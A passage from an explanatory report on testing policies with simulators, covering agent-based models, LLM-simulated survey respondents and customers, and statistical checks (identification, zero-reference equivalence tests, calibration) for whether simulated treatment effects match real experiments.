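The version with reactions did best by a wide margin on infections, but its advantage on unemployment was smaller. If the rate is in percentage points, its typical error on unemployment was about 5 points, compared with 6.4 for the hand-written rules. Chopra and colleagues also acknowledge data contamination. The language model's training text may have included information about the pandemic, in which case part of its success would be due to memory.

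Neither check tested an intervention. The team then asked why the Omicron variant, which they describe as two to three times as transmissible as Delta, caused 5 to 20 times as many cases. They simulated the Delta wave again but told the language model that the pandemic had lasted 30 weeks longer. Fewer people isolated, and the wave grew. Next, they simulated the Delta wave with Omicron's transmissibility. The peak was higher than in the original Delta wave but lower than in the real Omicron wave, and they attributed the remaining gap to people's fatigue with precautions.

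Nobody can check the first run directly, because the Delta wave did not arrive 30 weeks later. Omicron could infect many people who were immune to earlier variants, which might also explain the result of the second run. A model with less fatigue and more reinfection might match the same case numbers. The two models would lead to different policies, because a campaign to renew people's caution addresses fatigue and an updated vaccine addresses lost immunity.

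### Two models with the same past

Rival models can fit the records equally well because different causes often produce the same totals. Chopra and colleagues give the example of the average number of people whom one infected person infects. It may be high because people meet often or because the virus passes easily, and you can't tell which from the number alone.

Suppose that in model A an infected person meets 20 people and infects 6 per cent of them, while in model B an infected person meets 10 people and infects 12 per cent. Each case leads to 1.2 new cases in both models, so they predict the same growing outbreak and fit the case records equally well. The government is now considering a rule that nobody may meet more than 10 people.

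| | New infections per case, no rule | With a limit of 10 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Model A predicts that the rule will end the outbreak, and model B predicts that it will have no effect. A survey of how many people residents meet would show within a week which model is right, while another year of case numbers would not. Both models give the same result for some policies. For example, masks that halve the risk of each contact would lower the figure to 0.6 in both.

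Economists call this the identification problem. Rawat describes it as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations, and calls it the defining challenge of econometrics. An agent that keeps only the best-fitting model will never notice the problem. If it keeps every model that fits about equally well and runs the proposed policy in each, it can at least tell whether the answer depends on the choice of model, and which measurement would distinguish between the models.

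### A tax planner and taxpayers who both learn

The New York model used a language model to predict how people would react. In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced in 2020, simulated people learn how to react by trial and error. They gather wood and stone, trade, build houses and pay income tax, while a simulated planner learns which tax rates to set. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a later paper on the same system, describes the people as maximising their own utility under the planner's policy and the planner as maximising social welfare. When the planner changes the tax, the people learn new behaviour, so the model doesn't hold Lucas's θ fixed. Some learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

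Zheng and colleagues reported that the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over the baseline policies, which included a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. They also tested the taxes on people recruited online to play a version of the game. With these players, the AI tax achieved a trade-off similar to that of the Saez formula, but did better on a measure that gives more weight to the welfare of people with low incomes. The researchers counted this as a success, and it does show that the tax was workable with human players. But the 16 per cent advantage on the main measure did not carry over from simulated players to human ones, and going from a game to a national tax system is a much larger step.

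The 2021 paper moved closer to real policy. The researchers fitted its simulator to American data from the pandemic and let simulated state governments choose how strict their restrictions were, while the federal government chose subsidies. In the simulator, the learned policies gave higher social welfare than the real ones and still did well when the simulated infection rate was too high or too low. These comparisons tested the policies against errors in the simulator's numbers, but not against a state government that behaved differently from the simulated ones.

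The kind of people in the simulation affects what the planner learns. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) varied their goals and rationality. In repeated games with simple payoffs, a planner generally did best with the kind of people it had trained with. The paper's remedy is to train the planner with people who act in whatever way is worst for it, within a limit on how much they may lose by doing so. Planners trained this way did better in every case. The gain was larger when the limit was looser, because a tight limit left the simulated people almost no room to hurt the planner.

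In real economies the rules also change in response to people. If enough taxpayers shift their income between years, the government will close the loophole. For such cases, *ADAGE* (2025) offers a general two-layer framework in which simulated people and their environment adapt to each other.

### Policies that break when the model changes slightly

An optimiser can exploit errors in an agent-based model, as it can in any other simulator. Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a model with households, firms, a central bank and a government. They used standard reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the model, then changed the model slightly and ran the same policy again. These small changes noticeably reduced the policy's effectiveness.

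The next experiments used several kinds of adversarial training, in which an opponent makes conditions harder while the policy learns. The resulting policies withstood the kinds of change they had trained on and also kinds they had not met in training. Robust planning does not guarantee the latter.

The study is good evidence that an agent should test its preferred policy in altered versions of its simulator. These tests take few resources and can reveal a fragile policy before anyone uses it. The study is weaker evidence that adversarial training would protect a policy in a real economy, because even the unfamiliar changes were made to one simulator, and a real economy may differ from it in ways that no version of the simulator contains.

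### Artificial societies with known rules

Nobody knows all the causal rules of a real society, so a researcher whose forecast fails can't look up the reason. To avoid this problem, DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, funded artificial societies. According to *GT*, DARPA's summary of its Ground Truth programme, little was known about how accurate social scientists' models were, or whether the connections they found were causes or only correlations.

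Four teams each built a simulated society whose rules they knew and kept secret. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues (2022), in *Does big data serve policy?*, describe the programme from the position of one of the two main research teams, which had to study these societies from outside. Their names for the four were Urban World, where residents worked, ate out and made friends; Power World, with elections and competing groups; Disaster World, where people faced hurricanes; and Conflict World, a state with an insurgency and food shortages. The work lasted 30 months and had three phases, each with the same three tasks:

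1. Explain the society by drawing a diagram of its variables and the causal links between them.
2. Predict what would happen, including what would happen after a given change.
3. Prescribe actions to reach a goal, which the builders then carried out in the simulation.

The researchers could ask for surveys, experiments and other data, but every request went through a separate evaluation team, so they never spoke to the builders. In the last phase they received all the observable data, which came to hundreds of gigabytes.

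In the explanation task, the two main teams never found more than 27 per cent of a society's causal links, and at most 43 per cent of the links they proposed were real. The next table shows the percentage of their answers on the other two tasks in the last phase that fell within the range the evaluators accepted. The first figure in each pair is for Graziul's team, led by the University of Chicago, and the second is for the team led by Johns Hopkins University. The evaluators could not score these two tasks for Conflict World because of a fault in the simulation results.

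| Society | Predictions | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Urban World | 32 and 28 | 100 and 100 |
| Power World | 50 and 75 | 33 and 83 |
| Disaster World | 44 and 31 | 83 and 66 |

Except for one team in Power World, the researchers were better at steering these societies than at predicting them. The gap was even larger in the second phase of Urban World, where the Johns Hopkins team got all of its prescriptions right but only 4 per cent of its predictions. This is partly because a prediction had to fall within a set range, whereas some prescriptions counted as successful if they moved an outcome in the right direction. As with the reminder letters, the direction of an effect is easier to get right than its size.

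Another reason is that the researchers could test some of their ideas. In one task, they had to choose 200 residents of Urban World who would have as many friends as possible after a month by themselves. Residents chosen at random averaged 5.05 friends. Graziul's team could test four groups before giving its final answer. The first three, based on theories about age, education, income and distance, averaged between 5.87 and 6.36. For the fourth, a specialist in geographical data looked for clusters of homes whose residents already had many friends. That group averaged 15.04, and the final answer, a variation on it, averaged 14.10. The team found this "moderately unexpected", so it might well have submitted one of the weaker groups if it had relied on its theories alone.

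More data didn't clearly help. The evaluators found no significant relation between how much data a team collected and its scores, although the tasks changed between phases and there were too few teams for a precise answer. A third research team applied automatic causal discovery methods to the complete data from the first phase and found 26 per cent of the links in Disaster World, up from about 15 per cent with the smaller datasets, but its results in Power World got worse. The team's paper, *Explaining and predicting human behavior and social dynamics*, concludes that existing causal methods have clear limits when the data are large and noisy and contain many variables.

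Some of the failures came from the researchers' assumptions. They assumed that Urban World had families because it had a variable called "has Child", but the variable meant only that a resident had higher expenses. In Conflict World, Graziul's team assumed that people pursued fixed goals, but people's goals shifted with their experiences. The simulated societies were deliberately unlike real ones, so an analyst of a real benefits office would make fewer such mistakes. The analyst could also sit in the office and watch, which was impossible in the simulations. But an AI agent that sees only the office's database is in much the same position as the researchers were.

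Urban World had a separate process for eating, which Graziul's team never discovered because the other data seemed to make it obvious when people ate. The team's prescriptions about friendships succeeded anyway. In the third phase, the builders added disease, and the eating process was crucial to how it spread. A model without that process could have passed every test on friendship and still led to bad advice about an epidemic.

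## Do simulated people respond to an intervention as real people do?

The New York simulation and the companies' simulated customers both depend on a language model reacting to a change as real people would. Researchers can test this by giving a model the materials of an experiment whose result they already know. Models often predict the direction of an effect correctly when the outcome is a survey answer. They are much less reliable at predicting the size of an effect, or what happens when people have to act or influence one another.

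### From a profile to a predicted effect

A prompt for a simulated person usually contains a profile, a situation and a question. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) gives the example of a 28-year-old Black man who has a bachelor's degree, works very long hours in craft and repair, and is interested in history and racial equality. His situation is a social media feed of five posts, with an election 11 days away. The question is how likely he is to vote, on a scale from 0 to 4. To test a campaign message, the researchers put a banner above the question.

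The predicted treatment effect is the average answer with the banner minus the average answer without it. Unlike a real voter, a simulated one can answer under both conditions, in separate sessions that share no memory. The two groups are then identical, so only the banner and the randomness in the model's output can make their averages differ. This makes the model's reaction easier to measure, but no closer to a real person's.

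Some simulations give the model only a person's age, gender and education. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, which reports five systematic distortions in simulated people, gave the model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters in all. A profile that long contains a lot about what someone already thinks but may contain nothing about how she reacts to an intervention such as a letter.

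Researchers usually check such simulations by comparing simulated answers with real ones. Suppose the benefits office asks claimants whether they will renew this week, then compares their answers with those from two simulations. The figures are the percentages who say yes.

| | Without the letter | With the letter | Effect of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real claimants | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Simulation A | 68 | 72 | 4 |
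| Simulation B | 81 | 82 | 1 |

Simulation B gives much more accurate answers, but A gets the effect of the letter exactly right because its two errors cancel. An office that checked only the answers would choose B and conclude that the letter hardly works.

Simulated answers can also be wrong in a way that limits the effect a simulation can show. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) tested simulated respondents for the Pew Research Center and found that they tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. If 99 per cent of simulated claimants already intend to renew, a letter can raise that figure by at most one point.

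### Realistic answers, wrong effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated answers. Li and Ji used a climate experiment that had tested 11 interventions, such as telling people about the scientific consensus, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and score on a measure of environmental action. Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions. The table shows the average errors in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

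| | Error in people's answers | Error in treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models' errors were 1.07 times as large as the regressions' when predicting answers, but 2.10 times as large when predicting effects. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to participants' recorded answers, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better in general. But a check on answers alone would have rated the two methods almost equal and missed the twofold difference in their errors on effects, which are what a policymaker wants to know.

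The same check can also lead a team to the wrong prompt. A team that has not yet run an experiment can't compare effects, so it will probably choose the prompt whose answers best match those of real people. Li and Ji reproduced this choice using answers from 5,093 people in the control group, who had received no intervention. The best prompt by this standard, which gave the model examples of answers from similar people, increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

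Another prompt had the model reason from a person's values to beliefs and norms before predicting an answer. It reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations but did not consistently make the predicted answers more accurate, so a team that checked only the answers might have rejected it. Across countries, too, accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects (a rank correlation of 0.10).

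The largest errors were in predictions of action. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but in GPT's simulated data it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. This suggests that the model partly inferred what people would do from what they believed. If a benefits office used a simulation with this fault, simulated claimants who found a letter convincing would also fill in the form.

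This can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning prompt tied action to belief most closely and still produced the best estimates of effects. Li and Ji also tried telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes do. This improved the estimate for one intervention by about 2 points, made almost no difference for another, and worsened the estimate for a third intervention by 8 points.

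The three models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small or old by late 2026. Current models may make smaller errors. But even with a better model, accuracy in predicting people's answers wouldn't be a substitute for accuracy in predicting an intervention's effects. Li and Ji found no consistent relation between the two in further experiments covering 12 and 27 countries.

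### Seventy experiments and a high correlation

The most favourable evidence comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., *Nature*, 2026), which compared simulated effects with real ones. It covered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond to each version of the materials, and the difference between the average responses was the predicted effect. The predicted effects were strongly correlated with the real ones and about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation was 0.81 for the 156 comparisons on which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

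As in the robot tests, a high correlation doesn't show that the predictions are the right size. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, writes that GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. He adds that combining the predictions with human forecasts gave more accurate results than using either alone.

A model that predicts twice the true effect is as far off as one that predicts no effect. If a letter raises renewal by 2 points, predictions of 4 and 0 are both off by 2 points. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compares GPT-4's predictions for all 156 effects with predicting zero every time. The raw predictions reduced the mean squared error by only 10 per cent. Rescaling each prediction by a factor estimated from the other experiments increased the reduction to 66 per cent.

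An office with results from several past letters could estimate such a factor itself, but it would have to assume that the model overestimates the next letter's effect to the same degree.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large trials that each compare many interventions, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This test is closer to the office's choice among ten letters. Across unrelated experiments, a model can do well partly by predicting which opinions are easier to change, but that doesn't help it choose among letters that all have the same aim.

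### Results that the model may have read

As in the New York simulation, some of this success could be due to memory of results in the model's training text. Ashokkumar and colleagues could check this for the 70 experiments because many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training text ended. The correlation remained high for studies not yet published or posted by then, so memory can't explain GPT-4's success. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies and 0.85 overall.

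This check doesn't work for newer models. The archive is now public, so their training data may include the experiments, the results and papers about GPT-4's predictions. To test these models, researchers need new experiments or evidence about what each model's training data contained.

Shao and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 could recall a climate experiment before they used it to simulate that experiment. The model recognised the experiment in all 20 queries, but without a persona it didn't reproduce the published figure for public support that the experiment had shown participants. This makes direct recall less likely, although a published result could still influence a model that can't recite it.

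Leakage is a particular problem for an agent testing a new policy. Nobody has published the effect of a letter that the office has not yet sent, so a model that scored well by remembering old results would do worse at predicting the effect of the new letter. The agent could not tell this from the model's score.

### A prediction of no effect can also pass

Researchers who want to know whether a simulated effect matches a real one often use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, such as 3 percentage points. The simulation passes if the 90 per cent interval for its error lies entirely within that margin. With E for the simulated effect minus the real one, and SE for the standard error of that difference, the rule is:

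|E| + 1.645 × SE < margin

Many real interventions have small effects, and a prediction of zero is close to a small effect. Shao and colleagues therefore apply the same rule to a fixed prediction of zero, which they call the zero reference. Its error is as large as the real effect, b, and its standard error is that of the human trial:

|b| + 1.645 × SE_human < margin

If a prediction of zero effect would pass the test, then the simulation's passing is no evidence that the simulated people responded to anything. An office can check whether zero would pass before it runs the simulation, because the formula uses only the results of the human trial.

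Suppose the office has tested two letters on real claimants, and each trial measured the effect with a standard error of 1 point. It then simulates both letters and estimates each effect with a standard error of 0.5 points. For each letter, the standard error of the difference between the simulated and real effects is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 points. The margin is 3 points.

| | Letter A | Letter B |
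|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Test of a zero prediction | 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6, passes | 4.0 + 1.6 = 5.6, fails |
| Simulated effect | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| Test of the simulation | 1.1 + 1.8 = 2.9, passes | 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3, passes |

The simulation passes both tests, but its effect for letter A has the wrong sign. Only the pass for letter B is evidence that the simulated claimants responded. A simulation can also pass only if the human trial is precise enough. If the trial's standard error were 2 points instead of 1, the uncertainty alone would come to 3.3 points, and even a simulation that reproduced the real effect exactly would fail.

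Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for the 156 comparisons, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons, while predicting zero every time passed on 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. A simulation with no real response but as much random noise as GPT-4's predictions would pass on 61.4 on average. GPT-4's 58 passes alone are therefore no evidence that it can predict how people respond.

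The evidence comes from the other 84 comparisons, where a prediction of zero fails. GPT-4 passed 16 of them, while a simulation with no real response would have passed 1.58 on average. That difference is much too large to be chance, and it is consistent with the high correlation. But GPT-4 did not pass the other 68, either because its prediction was too far off or because the data were too imprecise to show a match. The analysis was exploratory, and a different margin would change the counts, but at every margin from 0.15 to 0.30, a prediction of zero also passed a large share of the comparisons that GPT-4 passed.

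Shao and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to simulate the 4,003 Americans in the climate experiment, some of whom had learned that 79 per cent of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. This message hardly changed people's intentions to express their views in public. The effect was 0.007 standard deviations in the real participants and 0.028 in the simulated ones, which counts as a match. The match is weak evidence of accuracy, because a prediction of zero would also have matched, and two smaller models matched even though they predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

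The message changed what real participants believed about other people's views by 0.351 standard deviations. The beliefs of Sonnet's simulated participants changed by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. But like real participants, the simulated ones who had most underestimated public support raised their estimates the most, and at nearly the human rate. Shao and colleagues chose to highlight the result on beliefs after seeing the data, so it needs to be confirmed. If it holds, Sonnet's predictions for this outcome would have to be multiplied by about five, whereas GPT-4's had to be halved. An office would therefore have to estimate the correction again whenever it changed the model or the kind of outcome.

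### From opinions to votes and clicks

Most of these effects are changes in questionnaire answers, but a benefits office needs to know what people will do. Shirani and Bayati tested simulated behavior by imitating an experiment on 61 million Facebook users. In the original experiment, a message showing which friends had voted raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while a plain reminder had no detectable effect.

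The simulation had nearly 20,000 users, with profiles from American census data and connections from Twitter. Three versions of GPT-4.1 chose the users' actions. The message about friends did better than the plain reminder, as it had on Facebook. But its direct effect on turnout was 3.9 percentage points, ten times the effect on Facebook.

The simulation also made the influence between friends too weak relative to the messages' direct effect. On Facebook, the messages led to about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through friends, so the indirect effect was 4.7 times the direct one. In the simulation, it was only 0.4 times the direct one. An agent using these results to decide whom to contact would underestimate the benefit of choosing people with many friends.

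The simulated effect was larger partly because the simulated users saw messages over 30 days and the Facebook users saw them on one day. Shirani and Bayati also note that other campaigns have raised turnout by 1 to 10 per cent, and that their simulated users had no competing demands on their attention. These explanations are reasonable, but an agent testing a new message would have no Facebook result to show that its prediction was ten times too high.

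The prompt may also have contributed. On election day, it repeated the likelihood of voting that the simulated user had last reported, and told the model to consider that number when deciding whether the person voted. Shirani and Bayati conclude from their results that stated intentions reliably predict voting, but the prompt largely ensures this in the simulation. A real person who works very long hours may fully intend to vote but not get to the polling station.

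*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) simulated 13,835 Twitter users who could like, repost or comment on posts, or follow their authors. At each of 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini received a feed of 40 real posts for each user. The researchers tested several ways to get users to engage with reliable news. The table shows the predicted share of users' actions that involved news.

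| Change to the feed | Share of actions involving news (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| Two news posts added | 7.6 |
| Four news posts added | 12.0 |
| Two added, apparently posted by celebrities | 15.0 |
| Two added and moved to the top | 40.8 |

The comparison with real people comes from a field experiment on YouTube that raised the share of news in people's recommendations. Each extra percentage point of news raised the share of news among the videos people watched by 1.36 points. In the simulation, each extra point of news in the feed raised the share of users' actions that went to news by 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 points with four.

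These figures are close, but they compare watching a video on one platform with liking or sharing a post on another. The field experiment also tested only adding news. Moving news to the top had by far the best predicted result, but nobody has compared its simulated effect with a human experiment.

There is good reason to doubt the size of this effect. When the feed was unchanged, 70 per cent of the simulated users' actions involved the first three of the 40 posts, and a post in first place got the same response whether or not it was news. Real people also pay more attention to the top of a feed. But they scroll through it, whereas the model received all 40 posts as one long text. Li and colleagues warn that language models are sensitive to the position of items in long texts, which may have inflated the effect. An agent that picked the change with the highest score would have picked the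 one most exposed to this error.

Simulated people can also be too competent. Shao and colleagues simulated five-person discussions in which each member knew different facts and an AI facilitator tried to get them to share those facts. Real groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts with the facilitator than without it, though the human experiment was small and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.5. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 played all five members, they mentioned 27.2 facts without the facilitator, so it could add at most 2.8, and it added 1.0. With another model, Mistral, the facilitator appeared to reduce the number of facts mentioned by 1.8.

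### Predicting a result and simulating it

A language model can predict the effect of an intervention and still fail to produce that effect when it plays the people involved. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 30 classic experiments from fields such as economics and social psychology. Each model first read a description of each experiment and predicted which way the effect would go. The same model then played all the participants, who saw only what a real participant would see and acted over several rounds. The results for the best model, GLM-5.3, are below, in per cent of runs.

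| | Right direction | No effect | Wrong direction | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92.0 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 84.7 |
| Simulation | 66.0 | 13.3 | 20.7 | 45.3 |

All eight models did worse in the simulation, getting the direction of the effect wrong in 21 to 35 per cent of runs. Some of these reversals are probably noise, because Zheng and colleagues counted any difference between the two conditions as an effect, however small. The gap may also arise because the models have probably read about these classic experiments, and a direct question makes it easiest for them to repeat what they have read. An agent that asked a model directly about a new policy might do much worse than 92 per cent.

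Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that build up between the intervention and the outcome. They use a small example to show that individual behaviour can look perfect while the group effect is reversed. Two people each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and the outcome is whether their second choices match. The first person always repeats her choice. If the second person can't see her choice, he repeats his own, and they match half the time.

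Suppose the second person can now see the first one's choice. Real people copy it, so the pair always matches, but simulated people choose the opposite, so the pair never matches. Showing the choice raises matching by 50 percentage points among real people and lowers it by 50 points in the simulation. Each person chooses 1 half the time in both cases, so a researcher who compared only how often each person chose 0 or 1 would find no error.

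The test results are consistent with this explanation. The more steps there were between the intervention and the outcome, the less often the simulations got the direction right. They did best on markets, reputation and labour, where the average difference between right and wrong runs was 53 points. The difference was 1 point for networks and communication, where people mostly affect one another. But there were only 30 experiments, and those with more steps may simply have been harder for other reasons.

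Adding participants to the simulation made no significant difference, and neither did giving GLM-5.3 its own correct or incorrect prediction beforehand. Rewording the general role-playing instruction did make a large difference. Zheng and colleagues tried five paraphrases with nearly the same meaning, and the model's score, originally 45, ranged from 22 to 59. The office would have no such scores for a new policy, so it couldn't tell which wording to trust. It could at least run several wordings and check whether the predicted effects go in the same direction.

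### Whether more work will solve the problem

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) that simulated people were already useful for pilot studies and exploration. They described the remaining problems, such as too little variety among simulated people and poor performance in new situations, as tractable. In July 2025, Anthis expected that another year of work could bring substantial improvements, according to Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico*.

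Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg were more pessimistic in a 2025 review of agent-based models that use language models. They found that many studies judged a simulation by whether its behaviour seemed believable, and that even the most rigorous checks failed to show that a simulation was valid for its purpose. They also argued that language models may worsen the old problems of agent-based models. A researcher can read a hand-written rule and see why a simulated person stayed at home, but can't do the same with a neural network.

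Larooij and Törnberg have nevertheless used the method to test proposed remedies for social media. Li and colleagues note that the two validated their simulated platform by reproducing known social patterns. This check shows that the platform resembles a real one before a remedy is applied, but not whether its users would respond to the remedy as real people do.

The two sides agree more about using simulations for exploration than about what a successful test proves. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common approach in which researchers show that a model approximates human responses in one setting, then treat simulated and real people as interchangeable in a related one. Companies that sell simulated A/B tests have to make the same inference. Its reliability depends on how similar the two settings are, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

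The evidence favours Anthis on American survey experiments, because GPT-4's predictions were also accurate for studies it could not have read. But it favours Larooij and Törnberg when people act and influence one another. More than a year after Anthis's forecast, recent models still got the direction of at least a fifth of the effects wrong in Zheng and colleagues' simulations. A stronger model may do better, but its developers would have to show this with new human experiments, since the old ones may be in its training text.

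Li and colleagues propose a test that would avoid this problem. Researchers would use the simulation to predict the effects of several interventions before running the experiment on real social media users. No model could have been trained on the results, and the researchers couldn't choose a flattering comparison afterwards. The obvious prediction to test from their own simulation is the untested one that moving two news posts to the top of a feed raises engagement with news more than four times as much as adding four posts elsewhere.

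## Can simulated customers replace a live test?

Some online companies run thousands of A/B tests a year, so they can check simulations against many real experiments. Each test randomly assigns visitors to either the current version of a page or a new one.

A live test needs many visitors when the effect is small. If 2 per cent of visitors click on a banner, measuring a change of 0.1 percentage points with a standard error of 0.05 points requires about 157,000 visitors per version. The test may run for weeks, while a simulation takes hours.

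### Amazon's simulated trials

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, the Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 comparisons from past marketing tests, each of which had measured whether new text, images or layout changed the share of customers who clicked. For each comparison, they picked 1,000 customers at random from the real test and gave a language model each one's behavioural profile. For example, the model might play a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics. The current banner in this example offers free shipping on orders over 25 dollars, the new one offers members 20 per cent off, and the model answers whether the shopper would click.

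Each simulated customer sees both versions, like the simulated voters in the previous section, here in random order. The estimated effect is the average difference between each customer's two answers. This design reduced the standard error by a factor of 2.4 compared with splitting the simulated customers into two groups. Achieving the same reduction with two groups would take nearly six times as many customers.

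Hut and Masoero divide the total error into two parts. Let E be the effect the simulator would predict if it simulated every customer in the real test:

estimate − true effect = (E − true effect) + (estimate − E)

The first part is the approximation error, which comes from the model and the profiles. The second is the subsampling error, which comes from simulating only some of the customers. Suppose a banner really raises clicks by 0.1 points, the simulator would predict 2.0 points if it ran on all customers, and a run on 1,000 of them predicts 2.3. The approximation error is then 1.9 points and the subsampling error is 0.3. Simulating four times as many customers would typically halve the subsampling error but leave the approximation error unchanged. Even a perfect model would have some approximation error if clicks depend on things the profile leaves out, such as what the customer came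 to buy that day.

Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026), in *SimGym*, found this limit at Shopify, which hosts online shops. Their simulated shoppers browse two designs of a shop in a real web browser. Adding shoppers improved both accuracy measures at first, but made little difference beyond about 500 per shop. With 600 per shop, the simulation still got the direction of the change wrong in about 31 per cent of cases across 20 shops.

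### What 70 per cent accuracy means

Amazon's simulation agreed with the real test on the direction of the effect in 70 per cent of the comparisons. This sign accuracy looks less impressive beside some simple alternatives:

| Forecast | Agreement with the recorded direction (%) |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 |
| Always predict a gain | 57 |
| Run the real test again | 69 |
| Simulation | 70 |

If a second test would contradict the first in 31 per cent of cases, as the third figure indicates, noise must have made many of the recorded directions wrong. Even a forecaster who knew every true direction would match at most about 81 per cent of them.

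The simulation matched about 47 comparisons, while always predicting a gain matched about 38. The two forecasts differ only where the simulation predicts a loss, so its lead of about nine comes from those predictions. If it predicted 21 losses, 15 of them (about 71%) were right, but if it predicted 41, 25 (about 61%) were. A company that wants to use the simulation to drop bad ideas before testing them needs to know how often its loss predictions are right.

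Another measure, sign overlap, compares the simulated and real probabilities that the new version is better. The simulation scored 0.70, while a forecaster who always answered "50 per cent" would have scored 0.75.

In the conference version of their paper, Hut and Masoero use 0.50 as the baseline for sign overlap and say that the simulator "captures directional signal". In the version with a fuller set of baselines, they say that the agreement is not clear evidence of such a signal. The second interpretation is more convincing, because the simulator tends to predict gains and most real effects were gains.

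The simulation did worse on launch decisions. Hut and Masoero classed a version as ready to launch if the probability that it was better exceeded 66 per cent, as harmful if that probability was below 33 per cent, and as inconclusive in between. Simulated and real results fell into the same class in 41 per cent of comparisons, against 33 per cent expected by chance. The standard error was 6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

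One reason is that the simulated effects were far too large, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. For example, if a real test finds a gain of 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.2, the probability that the new version is better is about 60 per cent, so the result is inconclusive. If a simulation of the same change gives a gain of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, the calculated probability is almost 100 per cent, which would favour a launch.

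### A 77-fold improvement

To correct the size of the effects, Hut and Masoero calibrated the simulator with data from before each test:

1. They hid each customer's earlier clicks from the model and had it predict them, using only the current version of the page.
2. They compared the predictions with the real clicks and fitted a curve that turns one into the other.
3. They applied this curve to the simulated answers for both versions in the test.

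Using a curve to correct how often simulated customers click reduced the squared error about 77-fold across 16 experiments, after noise in the real results was subtracted. But because the curve comes from a period when nobody had seen the new version, it contains no information about how real customers respond to the change.

The arithmetic is simple if each simulated customer answers yes or no. Suppose that before the test, 3 per cent of the customers with a simulated yes really clicked, and 1 per cent of those with a simulated no. Calibration replaces each yes with 0.03 and each no with 0.01, so:

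calibrated effect = (0.03 − 0.01) × simulated effect

A simulated gain of 5 points shrinks to 0.1 points. Every effect in that test shrinks by the same factor, so this doesn't change which banner is predicted to do best or whether a banner is predicted to produce a gain or a loss.

Shrinking the simulator's predictions toward zero could by itself produce an improvement as large as Amazon's. If the true gain is 0.5 points and the simulator predicts 5, the squared error is 20.25. Predicting zero, which doesn't require a simulation, reduces the squared error to 0.25, an 81-fold improvement.

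The zero-reference check from the previous section would help here, by comparing the calibrated predictions with a prediction of zero on the same 16 experiments. A further check would be to shuffle the calibrated predictions among the experiments. If the error stayed the same, the predictions would contain nothing specific to each banner. More generally, let ρ be the correlation between simulated and real effects, measured around zero. The best possible rescaling of the simulated effects then gives:

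squared error = (1 − ρ²) × squared error of predicting zero

With a correlation of 0.3, the simulation would remove only 9 per cent of the error left by predicting zero. With no correlation, it would remove none of that error, but calibration could still appear to produce a 77-fold improvement.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) gives two conditions that a calibration must meet to recover a real effect. First, the simulated answer, together with what the company knows about the customer, must capture everything the change does to real behaviour. Second, the relation between simulated and real answers must stay the same in the new test. Past tests can show that these conditions fail, but not that they hold for a new kind of change.

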